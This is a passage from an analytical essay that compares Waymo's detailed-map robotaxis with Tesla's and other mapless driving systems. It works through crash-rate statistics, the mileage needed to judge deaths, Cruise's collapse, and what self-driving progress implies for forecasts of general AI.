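For taxis in dense cities, then, the cost argument against maps has not held up. Waymo has not tested it on country roads.

### Waymo's crash rate against human drivers

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison between its crashes and those of people driving in the same places. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) explained the method in a journal article on the first 56.7 million driverless miles. The Waymo data come from the crash reports that NHTSA requires. For human drivers, the researchers took police crash records from the counties where Waymo operates, kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and divided the number of crashes by the miles those vehicles drove. They then gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since a busy city centre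 has more crashes per mile than its suburbs. Police records miss roughly a third of injury crashes, so the researchers raised the human injury crash rate to account for them. Both sets of data include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

In June, Waymo (2026) published results for 220 million miles, and in September it extended them to 270 million. Both sets of results cover Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, but not the ten newer cities.

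| Kind of crash | Reduction through March 2026 | Reduction through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or has a serious injury | 94% | 95% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 82% | not given |
| Anyone reports an injury | 82% | 82% |
| A pedestrian is hurt | 93% | 93% |
| A cyclist is hurt | 84% | 86% |
| A motorcyclist is hurt | 84% | 82% |

The percentages are based on few serious crashes. Waymo estimates that it had 47 fewer through March than human drivers would have had. If that is a 94 per cent reduction, human drivers would have had about 50 and Waymo had about three. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large. The numbers for a single city are much smaller. Waymo reports no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. Typical drivers would have had 1.2 on average over that distance, but they would have had none about 30 per cent of the time. Atlanta's figures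 for airbag deployments and for injuries of any kind are statistically significant, and are better evidence.

Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said of the June release that the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions and that the method takes care to address differences between the human and Waymo data.

Because of empty miles, Waymo's headline reduction in injury crashes overstates its driving skill. An empty car has no occupants to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one. Suppose that in half of all injury crashes the only people hurt are in the car being counted, and that Waymo's cars are empty half the time. The human benchmark of 100 should then be 75, and about 30 per cent of Waymo's reduction would come from empty cars rather than skill. Waymo's 18 would still be 76 per cent below the adjusted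 benchmark. Empty seats also make no difference to pedestrian injuries, where the reduction is larger.

Another complaint is that the average human driver is a weak benchmark, because the average includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones, and people in older cars without automatic braking. Waymo's response is a simulation it published in 2022, which reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. Waymo also tested a model of a driver who is always sober and attentive. The model driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. This advantage is smaller than the one over real drivers, and it comes from a simulation, but it suggests that alertness explains much of Waymo's advantage, though not all of it.

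Crash counts also leave out most of what regulators have complained about this year. Illegally passing a school bus, blocking an ambulance or driving between cones into a closed lane isn't counted unless it causes a crash. The comparison shows that Waymo rarely hurts people in collisions, but it doesn't measure how well its cars follow a police officer's directions.

Waymo's record in minor collisions is harder to compare with people's, because people don't report every scraped bumper, while California requires Waymo to report any contact. Hubbard counts 201 collisions between July and September, or 6.0 per million miles, down from 291 collisions in the previous quarter. That rate is the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published such data.

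### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for years that a low injury rate does not settle whether driverless cars kill fewer people. Deaths are so much rarer than injuries that a fleet must drive an enormous number of miles before its death count can answer that question. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, calculated how many miles it would take.

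They took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet is exactly that dangerous, its chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}, \qquad p = 1.09\times10^{-8}.$$

To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet is no worse than people, its makers need a run so long that a fleet of human quality would manage it only 5 per cent of the time. Setting $e^{-pn}=0.05$ gives

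$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{p} = \frac{3.00}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo had driven over 270 million miles by the end of June 2026 and was adding four million a week, so it passed 275 million early in July and has probably driven about 360 million by now.

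But the calculation requires zero deaths, and at least two people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit cars waiting at a light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and a second car then struck the rider. Nobody has suggested that a better driver in the Waymo would have prevented either death. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of fault, though, and a comparison of death rates has to do the same, because the human rate also includes deaths in crashes where the driver did nothing wrong.

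Each death raises the mileage the test demands. The same reasoning, with the Poisson distribution for rare events, gives these figures:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo has had two deaths in 360 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as American drivers would average 3.9 deaths over that distance, but would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time. With two deaths, Waymo would need some 220 million more miles, or about another year at its present rate, to rule out luck as the reason its number is lower.

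The human death rate used as the benchmark could be too high or too low. Waymo drives mostly on city streets, which have lower speeds and fewer deaths per mile than the country roads included in the national average, and a lower benchmark would increase the miles needed for a comparison. But when a two-car crash kills one person, both cars are involved in a death, so the average car is involved in deaths more often than 1.09 times per 100 million miles, which would reduce the miles needed. The software has also changed many times over the miles Waymo has driven. The serious-injury figures, three crashes where human drivers would have had 50, don't depend on any of these adjustments. It would be surprising if a fleet that seriously hurt so few people killed as many as human drivers do, though a rare software fault could kill without first causing many lesser injuries.

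### Mapped services in China, and Zoox

Baidu, the Chinese search company, which also makes digital maps, has reached this point with detailed maps too. Its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, gave 3.1 million rides without a driver in the third quarter of 2025. In its best week that October it gave more than 250,000, compared with Waymo's weekly average of about 290,000 for the year. By November 2025 Apollo Go had given a total of 17 million rides and was operating or testing in 22 cities, a few of them outside China.

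Two smaller Chinese firms, Pony.ai and WeRide, sold shares in New York in late 2024. Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis in November 2025 and planned to have over 3,000 by the end of 2026. WeRide had about 750 and was starting driverless commercial service in Abu Dhabi. China allows only licensed companies to survey roads in detail, so the law can limit mapping even where cost does not. This gives Baidu an advantage over carmakers that have to buy their maps.

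Amazon's Zoox, whose car has no steering wheel, is much smaller than Waymo. It began giving free public rides around the Las Vegas Strip in September 2025 and in parts of San Francisco two months later. A year on, MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026) reported that Zoox was starting tests with human supervisors in Houston and San Diego. Zoox also has detailed maps but has grown more slowly than Waymo.

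These services make it unlikely that Waymo's success is a fluke of one company's engineering. It is much harder to tell from them how much the map contributes, because they all use lidar too.

### Cruise had the map as well

Cruise had detailed maps, lidar and a wealthy owner, General Motors, which bought it in 2016. It began carrying the public in San Francisco without drivers in 2022. In August 2023 California let both Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour, and Cruise was already expanding into other states.

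On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. Cruise's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise did not at first make clear to regulators that the car had dragged her. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion.

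A map of kerbs and lanes could not have shown the Cruise car that a person was underneath it. Cruise had a sensible written rule for the situation its software identified, but the software was wrong, so following the rule made things worse. Cruise had also driven only about five million miles without a driver by then. At the human rate, one death would be expected in about 18 times that distance, so deaths could not have shown whether Cruise was safe. One terrible misjudgement and the loss of trust that followed ended the service.

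Waymo had the same kind of map and survived, so something else explains the difference. One possible explanation is time, since Waymo had been working for 11 years before it opened to the public. Another is that its funding did not run out. Its parent, Alphabet, reported a loss of $2.05 billion for July to September 2026 on the division that includes Waymo, against revenue of $372 million, and investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February. Waymo also had large learned models, which have taken over much of the work that engineers once did by hand.

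Launch times also support this. Waymo had a centimetre-accurate map of Chandler in 2016 and has one of Tampa now, and it took 54 months to turn the map into an open service in Chandler and 11 months in Tampa. Better mapping tools probably explain some of the difference. But Waymo spent most of the 54 months teaching its cars to drive on streets it had already mapped, and launches have become faster mainly because that learning takes less time. The maps were good enough for a driverless service all along. Only running a service without maps would show whether the cars can now do without them.

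## What systems built to drive without detailed maps have achieved

Tesla has run a Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, at first with a person on board to watch the software. The cars use cameras, without lidar or a centimetre-accurate map. By July 2026 they were driving without supervision in six metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida. Tesla's driver-assistance product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, works on almost any American road as long as the driver keeps watching it. Several Chinese carmakers and Wayve, a London company, also have supervised systems that don't use detailed maps.

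### Ten years of forecasts

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware needed to drive themselves. Musk said one would travel from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 with nobody touching the controls, but Tesla never made the trip. At the 2019 event where he dismissed detailed maps, Miller recalls, he predicted that "over a million" Teslas would have complete self-driving hardware and features by the middle of 2020.

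The hardware claim was also wrong. Tesla now accepts that Hardware 3, the computer it was installing in its cars in 2019, can't run driverless software. Before the October 2026 earnings call, shareholders asked when owners of those cars would learn whether they could get a free upgrade. According to Lambert, Tesla skipped the question and answered lower-ranked ones.

Tesla's programmers had written much of the code that chose the car's path by hand. Version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of that code with a single end-to-end network trained on video clips. Drivers still had to watch the software closely. In mid-2025, a volunteer tracker recorded a critical disengagement, in which the driver had to take over for safety, about every 340 miles, according to Fortune (2025).

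In July 2025 Musk said that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to about half the US population by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). That October he told investors that Tesla had millions of cars that would become fully self-driving "with a software update", according to CapEdge's transcript, *TSLA* (2025). In January 2026 he was more cautious, saying that safe unsupervised driving needed roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Tesla's customers had driven nearly 7.3 billion miles with FSD by then, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training*.

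These missed dates are weak evidence about the need for maps, because developers who use maps missed theirs too. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo took eight, and its service was then limited to the suburbs of Phoenix.

### From Austin to six metropolitan areas

Tesla began in Austin with 10 to 12 Model Y cars, each with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. In early 2026 it began offering some rides without a monitor. Employees first followed these rides in a second car, but Tesla later dropped the second car and kept only the option of occasional remote control, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. Driverless rides began in Dallas and Houston in April, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July.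 In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still puts a driver behind the wheel.

On 3 September Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin, and Elluswamy announced one million unsupervised miles. The total has risen quickly since.

| Date in 2026 | Unsupervised Robotaxi miles so far |
|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 |
| 3 September | 1 million |
| End of September | nearly 2 million |
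| 2 December | up to 10 million |

The last figure is uncertain because, as Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Tesla did not explain whether its 10 million "autonomous" miles included supervised ones. Either is possible. Tesla drove 558,000 driverless miles in its best week up to mid-October. If that had kept growing by 15 per cent a week, a rate an analyst mentioned on the October call, the driverless total would now be about nine million. If growth had stopped in mid-October, the total would be just under seven million, and Tesla could have reached ten million only by adding supervised miles, of which it already had more than two million in July.

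Musk has declared victory over Waymo in Austin, where Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in the week ending 18 October. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, notes that the Waymo figure used for comparison, 406,000 miles, was its weekly average for April to June, and that nationally Waymo drove about seven times as far as Tesla. Subtracting Austin from Tesla's best national week leaves about 120,000 miles for the other five areas. That is an average of 24,000 each, about as far as 18 Waymo cars drive in a week.

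The fleet is hard to count from outside. Kothari reports that the crowd-sourced site Robotaxi Tracker puts the count at more than 1,300 vehicles. Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas by late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). In October, Tesla had 34 cars to cover an enlarged area in Houston (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*). Robotaxi Tracker's creator said that Tesla's map of the area included downtown places the cars would not serve, and the app quoted 40 minutes for a two-block trip (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'*).

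### What the crash reports can support

By February 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA over an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin. That is one every 57,000 miles, compared with one police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles for human drivers, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). The comparison is unfair to Tesla because human drivers don't report every minor crash to the police. Electrek included an estimate of unreported crashes and put the human figure nearer one every 200,000 miles. Fourteen crashes is a small sample, but Tesla's true average is probably no better than one every 105,000 miles, still well short of the human figure. Waymo's rate in California this summer, 6.0 collisions per million miles, is about a third of Tesla's 17.5, though the reporting rules differ.

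Those crashes happened with monitors in the cars whose job was to prevent them. They are a fair measure of how good the software was in its first months, but not a reliable one for the software of December 2026.

In July Elluswamy claimed "zero notable incidents" over the first 380,000 unsupervised miles and said this showed that a company could have "safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy with just cameras" (Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). That is far too few miles to support his conclusion, because ordinary drivers, at one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, would drive 380,000 miles without one almost half the time.

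Ten million miles is a better test. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers in its cities have a crash that kills or seriously injures someone about once every 4.4 million miles, or about twice in ten million. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would still have about a one in ten chance of driving ten million miles without such a crash. Tesla would need about 13 million driverless miles without one to be 95 per cent confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers on this measure. It should reach that distance early in 2027.

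### The maps Tesla does use

Tesla's cars do have maps, though coarser ones than Waymo's. At the company's AI Day event in 2022, Tesla's engineers explained that the network that works out lanes from camera images also uses a road-level map, with information such as the number of lanes and how they connect. The network treats the map as a prior, a hint that the images can overrule. The map can show that the road ahead has two left-turn lanes, for example, but the car must find their exact position from its cameras.

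Tesla also reconstructs places in detail for training. It combines video from many cars' trips through the same junction into a three-dimensional model, which provides the correct answers for training the lane network. The cars don't carry this model, but their network's weights may store some memory of the junction, as networks that draw maps have been shown to do. Such memory could cover many places, because Tesla's customers have driven a large share of American streets.

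Whether Tesla surveys an area before opening it depends on what counts as a survey. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists testing, permits and training for emergency crews among its preparations for new cities. Photographers have seen Tesla test cars with lidar on the roof, and in 2024 the lidar maker Luminar said Tesla had been its largest lidar customer for a quarter. Musk replied that Tesla had used lidar to check its cameras and no longer needed it even for that. None of this amounts to a map like Waymo's, but before the Austin launch Musk told CNBC that the cars would keep to the safest parts of the city and avoid any intersection Tesla wasn't confident about. A list of intersections to avoid is local knowledge prepared in advance, which the car would not have worked out by looking.

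The evidence that Tesla's cars need better maps is thin. Miller reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust. Waymo considers its map most useful in poor visibility, so a detailed map might help in these conditions. But one of the four crashes killed a pedestrian, whom no map would have shown. Radar or lidar would probably have helped more in that crash.

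### A geofence around a car that can drive anywhere

In 2019 Musk argued that a system that needs a geofence isn't real self-driving. Tesla's taxis now have a geofence, and customers' cars will too. On the October 2026 earnings call, Elluswamy said that customers would soon get the taxis' software, in version 15, and that the first private cars could join the Robotaxi fleet in about the second quarter of 2027. According to a Chinese account of the call, the cars will have to connect to Tesla's geofence and fleet-management system (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). The update was meant to make millions of cars self-driving, but an owner in rural Montana will still have to supervise the car (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

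Tesla replies that it is being careful. On the company's July call, Musk said "If we injure even one person, it'll be worldwide headline news", and that regulators would clamp down. On this account, the geofence marks where Tesla has checked the software, which would also work beyond it. That is reasonable, and it fits with the customer version, which does drive beyond the geofence with a person responsible.

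However, if Tesla has to check each area before it can trust the car there, the car hasn't yet reached Level 5, even if it can drive anywhere, because Level 5 requires a car that can be trusted anywhere.

Tesla's robotaxis do not use every road inside their service areas. In September a Cybercab rider in Austin said that a 10-minute trip had taken 70 minutes because the car could not use highways (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*). Customers' Teslas drive on highways all the time, and highways are among the simpler roads for software to understand. Tesla probably keeps its taxis off them because a mistake at 70 mph is deadlier and stopping is more dangerous. If so, a better map of the highway would not have removed the restriction. Tesla also excluded places in downtown Houston and, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone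 on robotaxis shifts*, often confined its service to outlying areas. Those limits look more like a judgement that some streets are too hard.

Tesla also plans to sell the Cybercab to customers and deliver the first ones by the end of 2026. Since it has no steering wheel, its owner can't take over outside the area where the car can drive itself. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, asks what anyone would do with one before the driverless software arrives.

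### How Chinese carmakers dropped the detailed map

XPeng, a carmaker in Guangzhou, began offering assisted driving on city streets in September 2022, using detailed maps. By the middle of 2023 the service covered only a handful of cities. Every new city needed a survey by a licensed company, and roads in Chinese cities change fast. Huawei, which supplies driving systems to several carmakers, introduced a version without detailed maps in April 2023. One of its neural networks detected obstacles without needing to identify them, and another worked out the layout of the road from the sensors. Both companies still used an ordinary navigation map to choose the route.

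XPeng made the same change and announced in January 2024 that its system covered 243 cities. By that summer Huawei, XPeng and Li Auto were all offering assistance nationwide. This expansion is the clearest evidence that detailed maps had been the bottleneck for assisted driving. Huawei's cars also show that a company can drop detailed maps and keep lidar.

Systems built to drive without detailed maps still need a driver. In March 2025 three people died in China's Anhui province when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on a motorway where roadworks had closed the lane. The assistance system had been steering until seconds before the crash. The following month, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising such products as "autonomous driving". In December 2025 the ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 cars, but only on specified stretches of road in Beijing and Chongqing.

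In China, driver assistance that doesn't need detailed maps is available almost everywhere, while driverless taxis operate in selected cities, on the same roads and under the same laws. Baidu, which runs the largest of those taxi services, uses detailed maps. Doing without them would save a taxi company money, so the established companies' decision to keep them suggests that the maps still help. However, these companies already had maps and little reason to risk a change.

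American software has no obvious lead here. On the October call, an analyst told Musk that automated driving seemed to have become standard equipment in China. Musk replied, 苏 reports, that Tesla had not yet really established a technical lead over Chinese carmakers there and was still seeking wider approval for FSD.

### Wayve's tests in hundreds of cities

Wayve trains a single end-to-end network to drive without a detailed map. In 2025 the company tested the network in hundreds of cities in Europe, North America and Japan, with a trained person at the wheel, to see how well it drove where Wayve had collected no data.

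Wayve's move from Britain to the United States was a more informative experiment, because the company reported how much local practice its network needed. The software had to learn to drive on the other side of the road, read new signs and turn right on red. Wayve found that about 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, brought performance up to the British level. That is a small amount of data, which ten cars could collect in a couple of weeks, but the network did need it, and the British system it matched still required human supervision.

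Wayve and Uber announced in June 2025 that they would try driverless taxis in London. Nissan has agreed to use Wayve's software in its driver assistance from its 2027 financial year, and Wayve, Uber and Nissan have since announced a taxi pilot in Tokyo. Like Tesla, Wayve does without detailed maps, but Nissan's prototype uses lidar and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. Wayve's results are evidence only about supervised driving until one of these services carries passengers without a safety operator on board.

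### Why a person in the seat makes such a difference

Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of September 2026, 苏 reports, compared with about 1,300 Robotaxis. Both use closely related software, so the difference in numbers needs an explanation.

A supervised car crashes only when the software makes a dangerous mistake and the driver fails to correct it. If the software makes one every $M$ miles and the driver misses a share $f$ of them, crashes happen about every

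$$\frac{M}{f} \text{ miles}.$$

Tesla claimed in November 2025 that drivers using FSD in North America went about five million miles between major collisions (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*), but very different software could produce the same figure.

| Miles between dangerous mistakes | Mistakes the driver can miss |
|---|---|
| 340 | 1 in 14,700 |
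| 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 500,000 | 1 in 10 |

With no driver to intervene, the first column becomes the crash rate. Going five million miles between collisions benefits people who use the system, but it doesn't show which row Tesla is in. The first row is too pessimistic, because many of the interventions in the volunteers' data didn't prevent a major collision and the software has since improved. A system in any of the other three rows can feel almost finished to its owner, because someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would see a dangerous mistake every five months in the second row, every four years in the third and every 42 years in the last.

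Long trips without an intervention have the same limitation. Around New Year 2026 a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported crossing the United States, about 2,700 miles, without taking over from FSD. This was roughly the journey Musk had promised for 2017, though Moss was in the car ready to take over. By October, Tesla's driverless fleet was covering that distance about 200 times a week, so a fault that occurred on one such trip in a hundred would occur about twice a week.

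Drivers also do work that nobody counts, such as pressing the accelerator when the car hesitates at a junction, sometimes choosing to steer in heavy rain, moving the car for a fire engine, and talking to police officers. A driverless service needs software or staff to do all of this, so Tesla's list of preparations for a new city includes training first responders.

### Whether driver assistance is a "false summit"

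Waymo argues that improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver is a "false summit". In the last of its ten lessons from August 2026, it says that only a system built for driverless operation and tested with no human in the car can safely reach mature Level 4, because driverless testing exposes situations that a supervising person would smooth over without noticing. Waymo named no rival, but Electrek read the remark as aimed at Tesla in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*.

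The history partly supports Waymo's argument. Miller notes that in 2019 Tesla had more than a billion miles of data from cars using its Autopilot driver assistance, while Waymo had about 10 million miles. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public the next year, but Tesla, despite having far more data, did not do so until 2026. Waymo's trouble with school buses and closed lanes also fits its argument, because these faults became clear only after years of driving without anyone on board.

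One argument for driving without detailed maps is that supervised systems already find the lanes, read the signs and pick the right traffic light on roads that nobody surveyed for them, which Waymo has never had to do at that scale. Tesla's system is now available in nine European Union countries, where more than 100,000 users have driven over 100 million miles. A system that had only memorized American streets would do badly there. If the hard part of driving is understanding an unfamiliar road, the companies building these systems have done most of it and still have to make the same skill more reliable.

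The work left depends on how quickly odd situations become rarer. Going from a critical intervention every 340 miles to a crash every 500,000 miles, the human rate for police-reported crashes, is an improvement of about 1,500 times. If each kind of odd situation is half as common as the one before, the software needs to master only 11 more kinds. If the $n$th kind turns up once in $10n^2$ hours, as in the other example, it needs to master 1,500 times as many kinds as it knows already. In the first case, Tesla's wide supervised driving would be close to full self-driving, but in the second it would be Waymo's false summit.

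Tesla's progress this year counts against the strong form of Waymo's claim. In August, when Tesla had announced 380,000 driverless miles, Electrek could fairly write that there was no clear evidence Tesla was about to generalize and overtake Waymo. Tesla has now driven at least fifteen times as many driverless miles, using software that grew out of driver assistance, so software developed this way can lead to a driverless service. But Waymo wrote "safely", and Tesla's cars have not driven far enough to settle how often they seriously hurt people.

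Nearly four fifths of Tesla's driverless miles in October were in Austin, where it has had the most time to find and fix local problems. A better test of generality would compare the crash rate over the first million driverless miles in each newer city with Austin's rate over the same weeks. If the software is as general as Tesla believes, the two rates should be about equal. At October's pace, the cars in a city like Tampa would take about 40 weeks to drive a million miles.

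## What self-driving tells us about when general AI will arrive

No company yet sells a car that can drive itself anywhere. Some people argue that if software still can't do what a teenager learns in a few months, AGI must be a long way off, and so must its dangers.

### Brooks's lower bound

Rodney Brooks argued in May 2019 that AGI cannot arrive before self-driving cars, because a machine with human-level abilities could surely drive. He did not claim that driving needs general intelligence. He based his timeline on Chris Urmson, a former leader of Google's car project, who had said that driverless cars would join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". That put AGI no earlier than about 2050, and Brooks expected it much later because he thought AGI would require far more than driving does. He concluded that nobody could yet say anything sensible about whether AGI threatened humanity.

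One commenter asked whether an AGI could drive, since driving seems closer to reflex than to reasoning. Brooks replied that a system that can't do what people can be taught to do is less general than a person and so isn't AGI, which makes his premise that an AGI could drive true by definition.

Brooks's date is easier to dispute. Another commenter quoted Urmson predicting small deployments within five years, then a gradual rollout over 30 to 50 years. Brooks insisted Urmson meant that Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away, but the quotation reads more like an estimate of how long driverless cars would take to spread once they worked. Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public 17 months after Brooks's post. On Brooks's premise, AGI can't come before the first car that can drive anywhere, but it could come well before most people own one.

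The premise also leaves open which forecast to change. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 and Level 5 a 20 per cent chance. If AGI would bring Level 5 with it, those numbers are inconsistent. Brooks would lower the first, but raising the second would resolve the inconsistency just as well, because an AGI built for other purposes could solve driving. Urmson's estimate is a reason to expect AGI later only if he allowed for that possibility, and nothing he said suggests that he did.

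### Forecasts and what became of them

Brooks has scored his own dated predictions every New Year since he made them in 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) noted that no company was claiming Level 5. He had also collected 20 forecasts about self-driving that executives made in or around 2017, and none of the 18 whose dates had passed had come true.

Brooks marked himself more kindly, with some reason. In 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and with Waymo in 15 areas, that looks likely to hold. He also said that no major city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He admitted that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like one eight years early, but he did not count it as a miss because people off-site help the cars. He described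 such services as "somewhat less" than Level 4, which is a stricter standard than SAE International's definition, since that allows this kind of help.

His doubts about Tesla have held up less well. In January he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service and that the Cybercab, its taxi without a steering wheel, was years from realistic deployment. The Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin eight months later.

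Optimists have also made forecasts that can be checked. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that Americans would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten cities by July 2023, and in *self driving car bets*, Christiano (2023) conceded a dozen or so of these bets. Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, so the wait was about 40 per cent longer than he had bet on. The same proportional delay would turn a ten-year forecast of AGI into fourteen years, though one example is a poor guide to the size of the next delay.

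Journalists saw the parallel too. Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, compared the AI industry's mood in January 2025 with that of the self-driving industry in 2018, when Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. Waymo's fleet was 4,488 cars last month. That gap is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it doesn't show that AGI and self-driving will be late for the same reasons.

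### Why can't I hail a robotaxi?

*If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* was posted in December 2023 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. It argued that driving is narrow enough not to need AGI, so AI should master it well before AGI arrives. If AGI were coming by 2030 or 2035, it would be odd for Level 5 still to be unsolved in 2023. The post also listed ways this argument could be wrong and said how plausible each one seemed, and events since then are relevant to all of them.

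| Way the argument could be wrong | The writer's view in 2023 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Driving is nearly as hard as AGI | Highly plausible | Driverless taxis work in chosen areas without AGI, but no car has reached Level 5 |
| AI improves so fast that AGI follows Level 5 closely | Moderately plausible | AI has improved very quickly, though not evenly across tasks |
| Cars lack internet-scale training data | Fairly implausible | Tesla's fleet produces about 500 years of driving a day, and its cars are still not Level 5 |
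| Robotics is too hard, or a powerful AI can do without it | Highly implausible | Humanoid robots still can't do generalized tasks, while AI has advanced quickly on screens |
| The computer in the car is too small | The most plausible objection | Waymo still has to shrink its models to fit them in a car |
| Cars can't learn by trial and error | Somewhat plausible | Planners now practise for billions of kilometres in simulation |

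Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that twelve years is a long time in AI. Twelve years before he wrote, AlexNet did not exist and neural networks were a niche field, so a whole new approach could appear and be replaced before 2035 without any sign of it in the cars of 2023.

A commenter on Christiano's post worked out how much a larger driving chip would reduce a car's range. Tesla's chip used about 36 watts, so in ten hours of driving it would use 0.36 kWh of a 55 kWh battery, less than 1 per cent. A chip ten times as large would reduce the range by about 6 per cent, and one a hundred times as large would remove most of it. The EA Forum writer wondered why Tesla didn't fill the boot of a car with processors. Eight data-centre processors at 700 watts each would drain the same battery in ten hours even with the car parked. But they would use only a tenth of it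 in an hour, long enough for an experiment. Limited power can therefore explain why customers don't have a car that can drive anywhere, but not why nobody has demonstrated one.

### Able to drive, and trusted to drive everywhere

Brooks's argument switches between "able to drive" and "deployed as a self-driving car". An AGI running in a data centre might understand every road scene and still be unable to steer, because its answers arrive half a second late. A human driver steering a car in another city over a slow video link would also do badly, but nobody would conclude that they couldn't drive.

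Even an AGI that ran fast enough to drive would start without a safety record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating a self-driving car's safety would take 275 million miles without a death, which a thousand cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 15 months to cover. Some cities would also have to change their laws.

These delays don't explain the whole gap. Dolgov said early this year that general models retrained to steer were still "orders of magnitude" short of what a driverless car needs. This is better evidence about general models than the lack of Level 5 cars, because it concerns how well the models drive rather than whether anybody has approved, built and sold a car. Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that one reason for the shortfall is that even models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate, and a car can't refresh and try again.

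### The Riemann hypothesis before the left turn

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No car had reached Level 5 by then, so AI's driving was a very poor guide to its mathematical ability.

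The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of reversal in 1988. He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving but very little time to refine abstract reasoning. People find the older skills effortless, so they underestimate how hard they are. As a current example of Moravec's paradox, Brooks notes that a four-year-old can open a door with an unfamiliar kind of handle and close it safely, while robots still struggle to do so.

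Christiano applied the same idea to cars in 2023, writing that driving could easily be as hard as being an engineer or a scientist, or harder, so we shouldn't expect AI to master it first. The Riemann proof fits that view. Moravec's paradox is a rough guide, though, because it doesn't separate the hard parts of driving from the easy ones. Software could detect cars and pedestrians fairly well years before it could prove deep theorems.

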